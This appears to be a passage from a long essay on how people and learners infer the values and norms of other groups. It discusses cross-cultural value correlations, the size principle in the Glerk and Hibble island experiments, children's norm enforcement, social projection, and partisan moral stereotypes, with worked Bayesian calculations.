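With about 1,000 respondents, a correlation must be further than 0.08 from zero to be significant at the 1% level. The correlation between positive and negative reciprocity within countries averages only 0.01. If the true correlation were 0.01 everywhere, chance would make it significant in about one country. It was significant in 19, so the correlation must differ between countries. A standard deviation of about 0.06 in the true correlations would produce that number. The same calculation for altruism and trust gives about 0.07.

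These differences are small. Correcting for noise might double them, to perhaps 0.14, which is still far less than in the woman's case, where the correlation was 0.8 in the town and zero in the valley. An error of 0.14 in the correlation increases a prediction's squared error by only about 2% of the variance. For altruism, reciprocity and trust, a learner could therefore estimate one set of correlations from many countries and apply it to a new one without much risk.

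Schwartz's theory of values arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. People who give high priority to universalism, for instance, should tend to give low priority to power. If this arrangement holds in every culture, an observer can use one of a stranger's values to predict the others.

Children aged 7 to 11 already show the broad value structure typical of adults, along with the usual ranking of values. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports this from picture-based surveys of 3,088 children in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand. These six countries are all in Europe, North America or Oceania, so the study is only a limited test of whether the pattern is universal.

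Among adults, the circle is clearer in some countries than in others. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011) concluded from European Social Survey data that the model fits "somewhat less well in less developed societies", though "somewhat" may understate the difference. One axis of the circle runs from growth to protection. In survey data from 33 countries, this axis accounted for between 2% and 22% of the variance in answers, with the highest share in Austria in 2002. It accounted for less than 5% in samples from Romania, Turkey, Ukraine, Hungary and Slovakia.

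If the axis explains 22% of the variance in each of two opposed answers, it contributes $-0.22$ to the correlation between them, compared with $-0.02$ if it explains 2%. A learner who had found that Austrians keen on novelty tend to care less about tradition would therefore find that pattern nearly useless in a country at the bottom of the range. Some of the contrast could come from noisier answers in the countries where the axis is weak, so anyone comparing the countries would need to measure that noise first.

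Centring can also make value structures look more alike than they are. Each person's centred ratings must sum to zero, so they trade off against each other, as the weights in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulation do, even if the person's values don't. If the centred ratings of ten values are equally variable, the average correlation between them is $-1/9$ in every country.

For altruism, reciprocity and trust, the evidence favours correlations shared by all groups. For the opposition between growth and protection, it favours a layered approach to the correlations too, where the learner estimates them separately for each country but pulls them towards a common pattern when data are scarce. In both cases, the learner should estimate the correlations from individuals within countries rather than from national averages.

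## Experiments on whether a rule binds everyone or one group

An observer who has seen a rule enforced in only one group has to guess whether it binds anyone else. Experiments on this question show whether people assume by default that the rule binds everyone or just that group. Surveys measure how much people care about things, but these experiments test beliefs about rules, so they are indirect evidence about priors on moral weights.

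Suppose a newcomer to an island sees four people break a rule by wearing ribbons. All four are Glerks, one of the island's two peoples. Some of the Hibbles, the other people, also wear ribbons, but nobody has said whether they are allowed to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) argue in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that children often have to learn rules from evidence this thin. Outside the law, people rarely state everyone a rule applies to, and parents who correct a young child mostly say "no!" or "don't!".

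### How four examples can narrow a rule

If the rule binds only Glerks, every violation is by a Glerk. If it binds everyone and both peoples are equally fond of ribbons, a random violation is by a Glerk with probability $q$, the Glerks' share of the population. Suppose the newcomer thinks at first that the two possibilities are equally likely. After $n$ violations, all by Glerks, Bayes' rule gives

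$$P(\text{binds everyone} \mid n \text{ violations}) = \frac{q^n}{1+q^n}$$

| Violations seen, all by Glerks | Glerks are 20% of the island | Glerks are 80% of the island |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 44% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 29% |

When the group is small, four examples make the newcomer almost certain that the rule binds only that group, because if it bound everyone, the examples would be unlikely to involve only members of a minority. The same pattern is less surprising when the group is large, so the newcomer would need 29 examples to be equally confident.

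The general version is the *size principle*. If examples are drawn at random from the set a hypothesis covers, the probability of $n$ particular examples is $(1/\text{size})^n$, where size is the number of items in the set. Each new example therefore makes the narrowest hypothesis that fits more probable relative to the others. *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with dice. A friend picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than 5. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as a ten-sided one.

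The calculation depends on how the learner got the examples. The woman from the town has seen only townspeople scolded for talking during a funeral, but she has never been to a funeral in the valley, so she would have seen this whether or not the rule binds people there. Her examples are equally likely under both hypotheses and should not change her belief about which is true. The size principle favors the narrower rule only if the learner could have seen members of the other group break the rule.

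### Ribbons, hats and a visitor

Partington and colleagues gave the island problem to 480 adults. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group, each with the comment "This is against the rule". That group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the island's roughly 100 inhabitants, and the same share of each group, about 35%, wore ribbons. The participants then judged whether other ribbon-wearers, including a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg, were breaking the rule. They repeated the task with hats.

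The table gives the proportion of participants who applied the rule to each individual. The last column gives the probability, from the formula above, that the rule binds everyone.

| Sampled group's share of the island | Member of the same group | Member of the other group | Visitor | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
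| 100% | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The larger the sampled group, the more often the adults extended the rule to the other group, which is the direction the size principle predicts. They also had to put the rule into words, and the proportion who stated one for everybody, such as "No hats allowed", rose from 30% to 33%, 50% and 78%.

When the sampled group was small, the adults were more willing to apply the rule to the visitor than to the other islanders. The gap was 14 percentage points at a share of 20%, and it shrank to 9, 5 and 1 as the share grew. One explanation is that the other islanders walked around in ribbons and were never picked out in the video, which gave participants some evidence that they were exempt, whereas participants had no such evidence about the visitor. A learner can have good reason to treat a member of a known group, such as the islander, differently from a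 member of a group never observed, such as the visitor.

The second experiment used 120 children aged 5 to 8 and only the 20% and 80% conditions. The 7- and 8-year-olds chose the narrowest answer, that only the sampled group had to obey, in a third of the usable trials in the 20% condition and 18% in the 80% condition. The 5- and 6-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody in both conditions, and chose the narrowest answer in only 8% and 15% of trials. Even in the 20% condition, the younger children applied the rule to the other group 66% of the time, compared with 38% for the older children and 28% for adults.

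The age difference is less certain than it appears from these percentages. Partington and colleagues had to drop 22% of the children's trials because the child did not apply the rule even to the group in the examples. In their analysis of single judgments, the interaction between age and condition was just significant for the visitor (p = 0.046) and not significant for the other group (p = 0.075). The younger children may also have understood more than could be seen from their yes-or-no answers, since those who could put the rule into words took the size of the group into account.

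### A lean towards everyone

Both adults and children applied the rule to the other group more often than the unbiased model predicts. Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior that favours inclusive rules. They suggest that this prior could be an overhypothesis, like the one about bags of marbles, that rules apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. It could also be a bonus that people give the broad hypothesis afterwards if it fits the evidence.

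Some preference for broader rules is unavoidable. In the 20% condition, only seven members of the sampled group wore ribbons, and the video picked out four of them. By the size principle, a rule that binds just those four fits about nine times better than a rule that binds all seven, so a learner with no preference for broader rules would never generalise. A few children did state rules that bind only particular individuals, such as "Only certain Glerks cannot wear hats", but these made up just 5% of the rules that children stated. The finding that people are more inclusive than a model with equal priors is therefore less surprising than it sounds, and the size of the difference is more interesting.

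An inclusive prior alone can't explain the adults' answers. A learner who followed the formula would need to start out 99.6% sure that the rule was for everyone to end up at 28% after four examples from a 20% minority. The same learner would finish at 99% in the 80% condition, where the adults were at 48%. The single-group condition gives a more plausible starting point, because there the examples favour neither hypothesis and 71% of adults applied the rule to the other group. Starting from 71%, the formula gives 50% in the 80% condition, close to the adults' 48%, but 13% and 0.4% in the other two conditions, where the adults were at 39% and 28%.

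So the adults also drew weaker conclusions from the examples than the formula predicts. They may have suspected that the person who made the video had chosen to film one group. If they started at 71% and allowed a 15% chance that the video would show only that group whatever the rule was, the predictions become 27%, 33% and 55%. The 15% comes from fitting the same answers, so this shows only that the explanation could work. Random guessing could explain some of the rest but not all of it, since nine in ten adults in the 20% condition correctly applied the rule to the sampled group.

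Partington and colleagues compare the proportion of people who gave an answer with the probability that a single ideal learner would assign to it. This comparison makes sense only if people answer in proportion to their confidence. A learner who is 71% sure that a rule is narrow, but always gives the likelier answer, will call it narrow every time.

### Whether naming a group is enough

In *So it is, so it shall be* (Roberts, Gelman and Ho, 2016), the same invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, differ in a harmless habit, such as what they eat. Participants then judge a Hibble who behaves like a Glerk. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that children between 4 and 13 thought it was bad for individuals not to behave like their group. The tendency declined with age, and adults did not share it. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency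 replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports the same tendency in a version of the experiment in mainland China.

These results led to the view that people automatically assume norms apply to particular groups. As Partington and colleagues describe it, a child who thinks of a group immediately assumes that its habits are obligatory for its members and nobody else. In a 2020 review, Chalik and Rhodes argue that children expect every norm, moral or not, to apply only within some boundary. If that is right, people start by assuming that a norm applies to one group and need a special reason to extend it to others.

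The island experiment is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this view. All the participants who saw two groups heard the same labels and saw the same habits, yet their answers changed with the size of the sampled group. The youngest children, who should depend most on an automatic bias, were the most inclusive in deciding whom the rule covered. There could still be a weaker bias that works alongside statistical reasoning.

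The two kinds of experiment also give learners different evidence. A child who hears that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another learns about both groups, and a natural guess is that each has its own rule, whereas a child who sees four Glerks break a rule learns nothing comparable about Hibbles. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir had made a related point in a 2021 meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational?*, which covers 1,369 children aged 4 to 13. Earlier researchers had counted children as biased if they chose the group-bound answer more often than chance. The meta-analysis instead compares the children's answers with what the evidence made probable, and by that standard they responded sensibly.

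Group boundaries can even disappear as people pass a rule on. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, told American adults that purple berries were unsafe for Hibbles, and asked them to imagine being a Glerk parent teaching a child about the island. Other adults read these lessons and wrote their own for the next generation. In the first generation, only 9% of the lessons were bare instructions to Glerks, such as "Don't eat the purple berries". By the fourth generation, 44% were, and participants had become much more likely to say that Glerks forbid and punish eating the berries. People left out details to keep the lesson short, which turned a fact about one group's health into a rule for the other. An observer who found this rule among Glerks could easily attribute to them a value that nobody had held.

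### Broken games and broken balloons

Islanders who wear ribbons harm nobody, so children may treat a rule about ribbons differently from a rule against harm. *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012) tested this with 64 three-year-olds in Germany. The child, an experimenter and a puppet called Max wore the same bracelet and were "Daxos". Another puppet, Henri, wore a different bracelet, spoke with a French accent and was a "Fendi" from far away.

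In the game tasks, the experimenter showed the child how to do something arbitrary, such as using a suction cup to push a block across a board into a gutter. One of the puppets then did it another way, by tilting the board. In the moral tasks, the experimenter made something and the puppet destroyed it. For example, she drew a flower on a balloon and the puppet burst it. Each child saw one puppet act in four tasks of the same kind, with the experimenter turned away. The researchers counted the tasks in which the child protested.

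| | In-group puppet | Out-group puppet |
|---|---|---|
| Game rule broken | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| Object destroyed | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The children held their own group to the rules of the game and let the outsider play as he liked, but they protested about destruction whoever caused it. In a follow-up with 32 more children, Schmidt and colleagues removed the foreign accent and the phrase "We do it like this!", which might have suggested that the game belonged to one group. The difference in the game tasks remained, at 2.06 against 0.75. The children corrected both puppets equally often when the puppets failed to work a music box, so fear of the stranger alone doesn't explain the difference.

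The claim that children enforce moral rules equally on everyone rests on little data, though, because each condition had only 16 children and their scores varied widely. The reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −1.1 to 1.3 for the difference in the moral tasks, which includes a gap as large as the one in the game tasks. The contrast between the two kinds of rule is 1.19 with a standard error of about 0.70, which is suggestive but not significant by the usual standard.

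These three-year-olds applied a game rule only to the group it belonged to, whereas most of Partington and colleagues' 5- and 6-year-olds applied an equally arbitrary rule to everybody. The tasks may explain the difference. Schmidt and colleagues made each child a member of one of the groups, while the children in the later study watched two groups of strangers. Those children also heard that the island had rules, and a place's rules usually bind visitors. Age alone is a less likely explanation, since Schmidt and colleagues cite earlier interview studies in which 6- and 7-year-olds objected even when outsiders broke a convention.

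The victim in the moral tasks was always the experimenter, a fellow Daxo, so the experiment shows that children expect outsiders not to harm members of the children's own group. Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether children also expect people not to harm outsiders. Rhodes and Chalik (2013) varied who was harmed in three studies with 124 children aged 3 to 9. The children regarded harm within a group as wrong in itself, but harm between groups as wrong only because an explicit rule forbade it. In a study by Chalik and Dunham, as described by Yeshiva University, 4- and 5-year-olds similarly assumed that new moral rules mattered especially within a group.

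A rule can thus bind everyone but protect only some people. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti, a people of the Congo forests, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. The island task measures only whom people think a rule binds, so an answer that it binds everyone is not evidence that they expect outsiders to receive the same protection. Whom the rule protects matters more to an observer estimating someone's in-group weight.

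### Agreement as evidence

People also have to decide whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to some standard. May compares this to learning about the seasons. A child in Australia learns that July is a winter month and may assume this is true everywhere, until she notices that people in films treat July as summer. If both sides seem competent, the simplest explanation is that each is right about its own hemisphere. In the account May reviews, people reason the same way about morals, and come to treat "Stealing is wrong" as universal and "Don't marry your cousin" as relative.

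Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that consensus can be evidence that a claim is universally true, and report several experiments in which people treated it as such. A made-up example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose each person accepts a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true for everyone, and with probability 0.5 if it is true only relative to standards that divide people evenly. If ten out of ten people accept the claim, the odds that it is universal rather than relative rise by a factor of about 360. If they split five to five, the odds fall by a factor of about 165.

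As with the size principle, the source of the sample matters. If standards differ between towns but not within them, ten neighbours will agree under either hypothesis, so their agreement is no evidence that the claim holds in other towns. A learner who has met only her own people and treats their agreement as universal consensus makes the same mistake as the parochial observer in the kin example.

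In their last study, Ayars and Nichols found that people who gave up universalism still regarded highly unusual positions as mistaken. These people resemble an observer who expects norms to vary, but only within limits. The resemblance is loose because participants were judging which views are correct, and people could agree on a moral truth that none of them cares much about. The experiments don't address whether universalism itself is correct, which is a philosophical question.

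Adults may widen a rule more through reasoning about consistency than through evidence about violations and consensus. May points to the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people, which ran across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. He thinks a larger cause was that people learned that a daughter or a friend was gay, and could no longer accept that relationship while condemning others like it. A model that only counts examples leaves out this kind of reasoning.

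### Sharing norms in two Congolese villages

Most of these experiments use invented groups, which have no history with each other. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) studied two real groups, BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers, who live in the same villages in the Republic of the Congo. Among BaYaka, anyone who has food must share it, and others have a right to demand some. Bandongo treat resources as family property and trade between families. A third set of norms governs exchange between the two peoples. For instance, a BaYaka man who hunts for a Bandongo employer receives the animal's head, tail and guts, plus an agreed gift such as a headlamp.

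Lew-Levy and colleagues expected BaYaka and Bandongo children to learn the norms for sharing within their own ethnic group before those for sharing with the other group, since regular exchange between the groups begins only in adolescence. They had children aged 5 to 17 and adults play a version of the Dictator Game, in which one person decides how to divide something with another, and looked for the age at which children's choices matched those of adults. Children instead acquired both kinds of norm in middle childhood. In interviews, adults said they had learned to share from parents and peers, among others. Bandongo adults mostly described instruction, while BaYaka adults mostly described observation and imitation.

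This is evidence against the idea that rules about outsiders necessarily come later, at least where children see the two groups cooperate regularly. A learner in these villages also needs more hypotheses than "everyone" or "one group", because what a person owes depends on the groups of both the giver and the receiver. A learner who knows how BaYaka treat each other and how Bandongo treat each other still doesn't know how the two groups treat one another.

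Such norms can mislead an observer who estimates moral weights from choices. A Bandongo family that keeps most of the meat may only be following terms that both sides accept, and might be generous where no custom applies. The observer might still conclude that the family gives BaYaka a low weight.

### From rules to weights

In the island task, a participant who applies the ribbon rule to the visitor is judging that the visitor is doing something wrong, not predicting whether the visitor minds or how often Zorgs wear ribbons. An observer could be certain that a rule binds all of humanity and still expect strangers to ignore it. Whether people apply a rule to everyone or to one group is therefore not evidence of whether they use a single learned norm or a group-specific prior for values.

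Children seem to distinguish shared norms from individual preferences. Partington and colleagues cite studies in which children who learned a norm or a word from one person expected other members of the group to share it, but treated preferences as specific to the individual. A fixed common prior fits how the children treated preferences, but extending norms to other people requires a prior with a learned centre. People may well use different priors for different things. Moral weights fall awkwardly between norms and preferences, because a person's devotion to kin is partly a preference and partly a response to what others expect.

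Rules and preferences can also favor different choices. Lew-Levy and colleagues describe an experiment in which German children aged 6 to 9 were more likely to share when the researchers told them to share as they thought they *ought* to than when they could share as they *wished*. An observer who saw only the first kind of choice would overestimate how much these children care about the other person. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, a study of 3.5-year-olds, states its main result in its title, but the norm and preference statements the children heard differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

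The separation isn't complete, however. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews evidence that children and adults confuse what is common with what is allowed. In one survey, adults from 30 European countries rated questionable acts such as paying cash to avoid tax, and they found the acts they thought were more common easier to justify. If people confuse the two this readily, a belief about whom a rule binds could affect their predictions about what strangers value. An experimenter could test this by adding a question to the island task about how likely the visitor is to take off the ribbon if nobody is looking.

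The size principle applies to weights more directly than the experiments do. Suppose the woman from the town considers two hypotheses about a distant country. In one, people's weights on kin lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and in the other they all lie between 0.1 and 0.3, with every value in the range equally likely. If she meets four people from the country and all of them fall in the narrow range, the odds of the narrow hypothesis against the wide one rise by a factor of $5^4$, or 625, the same factor as after four violations by a 20% minority. She can then predict a fifth person's weight much more precisely. But if the four are brothers, they may be alike because they grew up in the same house, and she has learned much less about their country than the calculation implies.

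## How people guess outsiders' values, and how accurately

An observer who has met nobody from a country still knows her own values well, and people do use themselves as evidence about others. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) describes a 1931 study in which students who admitted to more cheating in an exam also expected more cheating by others. More than a hundred later studies found the same link between people's own characteristics and their estimates of how common those characteristics are. Psychologists call this *social projection*. How much people project, and onto whom, is evidence about which prior they use.

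### Oneself as a sample of one

In 1977 Ross, Greene and House named the link between people's own opinions and their estimates of others' opinions the "false consensus effect" and treated it as an error. If people who like a film estimate its popularity to be higher than people who dislike it do, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. Ross, Greene and House also thought that people with any other information should ignore their own opinion, since it is only a single case.

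Hoch in 1987 and Dawes in 1989 replied that a single case is still evidence. Krueger and Clement explain this with an urn of coloured chips. Someone who thinks every proportion of blue chips is equally likely starts with an estimate of 1/2 for the blue share. By Bayes' rule, drawing one blue chip raises her estimate to 2/3, while drawing another colour lowers it to 1/3. Two people with different draws can therefore disagree by 33 percentage points without either having reasoned badly, and so can two people who treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think.

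Projection also tends to make guesses more accurate, because most people are in the majority on most questions. Krueger and Clement imagine four film actors, two liked by 70% of film-goers and two liked by 30%. If tastes for the four are independent, about 65% of film-goers have tastes that correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and only 8% have tastes that correlate negatively. The rest like all four actors, like none of them, or have tastes that don't correlate with popularity.

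However, this argument only justifies giving one's own answer as much weight as the answer of any other randomly chosen person. To test whether people give it more weight, Krueger and Clement had 122 students at Brown University agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory, then estimate what percentage of adults would agree with each. They correlated each student's answers with the errors in that student's estimates. The correlation should be about zero for a student who projects by the right amount. The average was 0.16, so the students overestimated agreement with themselves. The correlation between their answers and the estimates themselves was 0.35, which includes the projection that Hoch and Dawes defend.

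The bias was hard to remove. Krueger and Clement warned some students about it, showed others the true percentage after every estimate, and did both with a third group. None of this reduced it significantly. In a second experiment, participants' own answers affected their estimates more than another person's answer did, although the two are equally informative statistically. In a third, participants still projected after learning that 20 randomly chosen others had all given the same answer. If all proportions are considered equally likely beforehand, someone who agrees with those 20 should estimate that 96% of people would give that answer, and someone who disagrees should estimate 91%, so one's own answer should hardly matter.

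The first experiment used statements such as "I like to flirt", so it gives only indirect evidence about moral weights. Brown undergraduates are also unrepresentative of adults in general. If students resemble each other more than they resemble other adults, part of the excess could come from treating a student's answer as a typical human's, as the parochial observer did with her town.

### How far projection should reach

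What one's own values say about other people depends on the prior. Suppose the woman from the town is unsure of the human average, with variance $V$ around her best guess, and has no evidence except her own weight on kin. Under the layered prior, her weight shares both the human average and the town's norm with a neighbour's weight, but only the human average with an outsider's. The fractions of the way she should move from her initial guess towards her own weight are therefore

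$$\text{neighbour: } \frac{V+T}{V+T+\sigma^2} \qquad \text{outsider: } \frac{V}{V+T+\sigma^2}$$

With $T = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.03$ as before, and $V$ also at 0.01, the four priors give these results.

| Prior | Projection onto a neighbour | Projection onto an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed common prior | 0% | 0% |
| Single learned norm | 20% | 20% |
| Group-specific prior | 40% | 0% |
| Layered prior | 40% | 20% |

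Hoch and Dawes's argument thus applies only when the observer is still learning the centre. If she already knew the human average, her own values would be no evidence about an outsider's. Under the layered prior, they would still be evidence about her town's norm, so she would move her guess of a neighbour's weight 25% of the way towards her own.

The main result of the meta-analysis *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005) is that people project onto both in-groups and out-groups, but much more onto in-groups. *‘They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me’* (Riketta and Sacramento, 2008) reports that, across the meta-analysis's 48 studies, the average correlation between how people described themselves and how they described a group was 0.46 for in-groups and 0.13 for out-groups.

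The layered prior fits this pattern best of the four, although a correlation of 0.13 is close enough to zero that a group-specific prior fits almost as well. Some of that correlation may not come from projection. If people rate both themselves and everybody else favourably, the two sets of ratings will correlate even if nobody used one to guess the other. Riketta and Sacramento control for this in their own experiments by accounting for how favourable each trait is.

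But people also project selectively when the groups are artificial. Riketta and Sacramento describe experiments in which participants ascribed their own traits to laboratory groups they knew nothing about. They list work with such groups among the studies that found projection onto in-groups and no significant projection onto out-groups. If an experimenter assigns people to groups at random, $T$ is zero and a participant's own traits are equally good evidence about both groups. A learner who understood this would project equally onto both. Participants might be carrying over a habit from real groups, where labels are often informative, but the habit does not show that they have estimated how much groups differ.

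People's guesses also depend on whether the groups cooperate or compete. Riketta and Sacramento asked 49 students at the University of Tübingen to rate themselves on 17 pairs of adjectives and to imagine workgroups that either cooperated or competed. A second experiment used psychology departments at two real universities. In both, participants saw the out-group as more like themselves when it cooperated with their own group. A rational observer could respond this way if she took cooperation as a sign of similar values. But in the second experiment, perceived similarity between the groups did not explain the effect, so people may just be reluctant to see a rival as similar to themselves. Competition is also weak evidence of different values, since two groups often compete because they want the same thing.

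In work from 2004 that Riketta and Sacramento discuss, Ames proposed that people project more and rely less on stereotypes when a group seems broadly similar to them, and do the reverse when it seems different. He found this pattern both when he measured how similar people felt to a group and when he manipulated that feeling. This is a reasonable approach, because one's own values are a good guide to a group's norm if that norm is likely to be close to one's own group's, and even a rough stereotype may be better if it isn't. The accuracy of people's guesses then depends on whether their first impression of similarity is right, and they often form that impression from an accent or a way of dressing.

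Uneven projection can produce a preference for one's own group without any hostility. *Social projection and cognitive differentiation co-explain self-enhancement and in-group favoritism* describes a model in which people see themselves as having more good attributes than bad ones, and project these onto others when uncertain about them. Suppose the woman believes that 70% of her own attributes are good and would otherwise guess 50% for anybody. With the layered prior's figures, she will expect 58% from a neighbour and 54% from an outsider. She thinks well of both, and rates the outsider lower only because she has less evidence about him.

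People do not project some values even onto others in general. Narciso, Mendonça and Mata, in *A Meta‐Analysis of Self–Other Differences in Prejudice*, found that people think others are more prejudiced than themselves, by 0.71 standard deviations on average, though the results varied enormously between studies. The two averages would be equal if everyone described themselves and others accurately, so people must either understate their own prejudice or overstate other people's. If an observer understates her own prejudice, projecting her self-description onto others will make her understate theirs too.

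### Liberals and conservatives guess each other's morals

People use what they know about an outsider's group to judge that person. In *People make the same Bayesian judgment they criticize in others*, participants judged two people differently for identical behaviour because the two came from different groups, yet condemned someone else for making the same judgment. The accuracy of such judgments depends on whether the assumed group norms are right.

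In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) compared the values people attribute to typical liberals and conservatives with the values liberals and conservatives report themselves. The participants were 2,212 American visitors to a research website: 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative. They completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to the in-group, authority and purity. In one part, people rate how relevant each concern is to deciding whether something is wrong, and in the other they rate how much they agree with moral statements. Participants answered some parts as themselves and other parts as they thought "a typical liberal" or "a typical conservative" would.

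The table shows the gaps between liberals and conservatives on the relevance part, which uses a six-point scale. Liberals scored higher on harm and fairness, and conservatives on the other three.

| Concern | Gap people imagined | Actual gap | Actual gap between the most extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1.31 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Fairness | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| In-group loyalty | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
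| Authority | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 1.32 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

People guessed the direction of every difference correctly but overestimated the size. Over both parts of the questionnaire, the imagined gap averaged 1.34 points and the actual gap 0.68. Participants might have taken "typical" to mean a party-line believer, so Graham and colleagues also looked at people who had placed themselves at the ends of the political scale. The imagined gap was larger than the gap between these extremes on all ten scores. The website's visitors were not representative of the country, so the researchers also made comparisons with a national sample of 1,001 people.

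If liberals and conservatives are equally numerous, political side accounts for about 10% of the variance in how relevant people find harm. It would account for 36% if the gap were as large as people imagine. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen conservative finds harm more relevant than a randomly chosen liberal nearly a third of the time. Someone who believed the stereotype would expect this about 15% of the time. Such a person is right to use group norms, but overestimates the difference between them and so gives politics too much weight when guessing an individual's values.

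Liberals made the largest errors when guessing conservatives' answers. Averaged over the ten scores, their guesses were off by 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for moderates and 0.41 for conservatives guessing about their own side. Liberals underestimated how relevant conservatives find harm by 1.50 standard deviations. Graham and colleagues conclude that liberals were the least accurate about both groups. The answers in their own sample support this more clearly for guesses about conservatives, because all three groups were off by similar amounts about liberals, between 0.21 and 0.30 standard deviations.

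Hostility can't be the whole explanation, since people also exaggerated their own side. Conservatives thought the typical conservative cared more about purity and authority, and less about harm, than conservatives really did. Another possible cause is that people think first of the kinds of members who are more common in the group than in other groups, even if they are a minority in it. Suppose 25% of conservatives have low concern for purity, 40% medium and 35% high, while the figures for liberals are 50%, 35% and 15%. Medium concern is the most common among conservatives, but high concern distinguishes them most, since it is 2.3 times as frequent among them as among liberals. If an observer weights each share by its ratio to the other group's share, she will believe that 58% of conservatives have high concern instead of 35%, and that 73% of liberals have low concern instead of 50%. She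 will exaggerate both sides, as the participants did, even if she dislikes neither.

However, the direction of a stereotype is not always right. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews work on moral dilemmas that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. Liberals and conservatives each presumed that a typical member of their own side was more sensitive to moral norms than a typical opponent, with effects between 0.45 and 0.83 standard deviations. In their own judgments, the two sides did not reliably differ in this sensitivity. Liberals were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives, but participants presumed no reliable difference there.

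People also misjudge their opponents' motives. According to *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, Democrats and Republicans both value democratic principles, but each side tends to assume that its own members are motivated by love and the other side's by hate. Each also severely overestimates how much the other dislikes and dehumanises it. This mistake can be self-fulfilling, because people who think the other side dislikes them come to dislike it in return. If a learner updated from such behaviour, its false prior would become more accurate.

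People can think poorly of their political opponents without thinking that those opponents have different moral weights. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* separates beliefs about intelligence from beliefs about morality. In the choice model, a person may support a harmful policy because he gives the victims a low weight, because he is wrong about what the policy does, or because his choices follow his values erratically. An observer who thinks he is stupid favors the second or third explanation, and can still believe that he cares about the same things she does. These explanations call for different corrections. Showing her that her opponents care about harm and fairness will not help if she already believes it and only thinks they are unintelligent.

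### Wrong about the average, or wrong about the spread

Graham and colleagues asked each participant for one typical answer, so their study measures errors in the assumed norm. An observer can also get the norm right but misjudge how much the members differ, which causes a different problem.

In the valley example, the norm for kin is 0.20 and the variance among people is 0.03. One observer believes the norm is 0.10 but has the variance right. Another has the norm right but believes the variance is 0.01. Before they see a man do anything, the first observer's expected squared error is 0.040, while the second's is 0.030, the same as with the correct prior. After one noisy reading, their errors are nearly equal, at 0.0204 and 0.0208, compared with 0.0171 for the correct prior. The second observer loses her advantage because she trusts the norm too much and moves her estimate only 20% of the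 way to the reading instead of 43%.

She is also far too confident. She expects a squared error of 0.008, less than half the real one. Before any reading, about a quarter of valley people fall outside the range she expects to contain 95% of them. The first observer's surprises are nearly all in the same direction, so she should eventually notice that her norm is too low. The second observer is surprised in both directions. Her errors cancel out on average, so she may never suspect her starting norm or her confidence in it.

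People often describe out-groups as more uniform than their own group, and a difference in sample size can produce this impression even when the groups are equally varied. Suppose the woman knows 50 townspeople and 3 valley people, and that the variance is 0.03 in both places. The most and least family-minded of the 50 will be about 0.78 apart on average, and of the 3 about 0.29. If she judges variety by the extremes she has met, the valley will look much more uniform. The average squared distance from the sample's own mean is less misleading, but it too comes out low:

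$$E\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2\right] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

This is 98% of the true variance for the townspeople and 67% for the valley people. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ would remove the bias, so the explanation works only for an observer who doesn't correct the spread in her sample.

How she meets people matters even more. If her three acquaintances are brothers, and half of the variance in the valley lies between families, dividing by $n-1$ still gives her only 0.015, and meeting a fourth brother won't help. Observers tend to meet outsiders in a narrow setting, such as one trade or one neighbourhood, whereas she meets her own people in every role.

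Sampling can also make outsiders seem more varied than they are. Suppose an observer has watched each person in her town for years but has only one noisy reading for each of many valley people. The valley readings will have a variance of 0.07, and unless she allows for the noise, she will think the valley people more varied than her own. The sampling argument therefore explains why outsiders seem alike when an observer knows a few of them well, or many of one sort, but it works less well when she has briefly seen a great many.

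### Exceptions that leave a stereotype unchanged

Meeting someone who contradicts a stereotype can correct it only if the observer counts that person as a member of the group. Assigning people to groups and forming beliefs about groups can be parts of one process, in which a person's traits first affect which group the observer puts them in, and the observer then updates her beliefs about that group. The hidden groups in the mixture model work this way.

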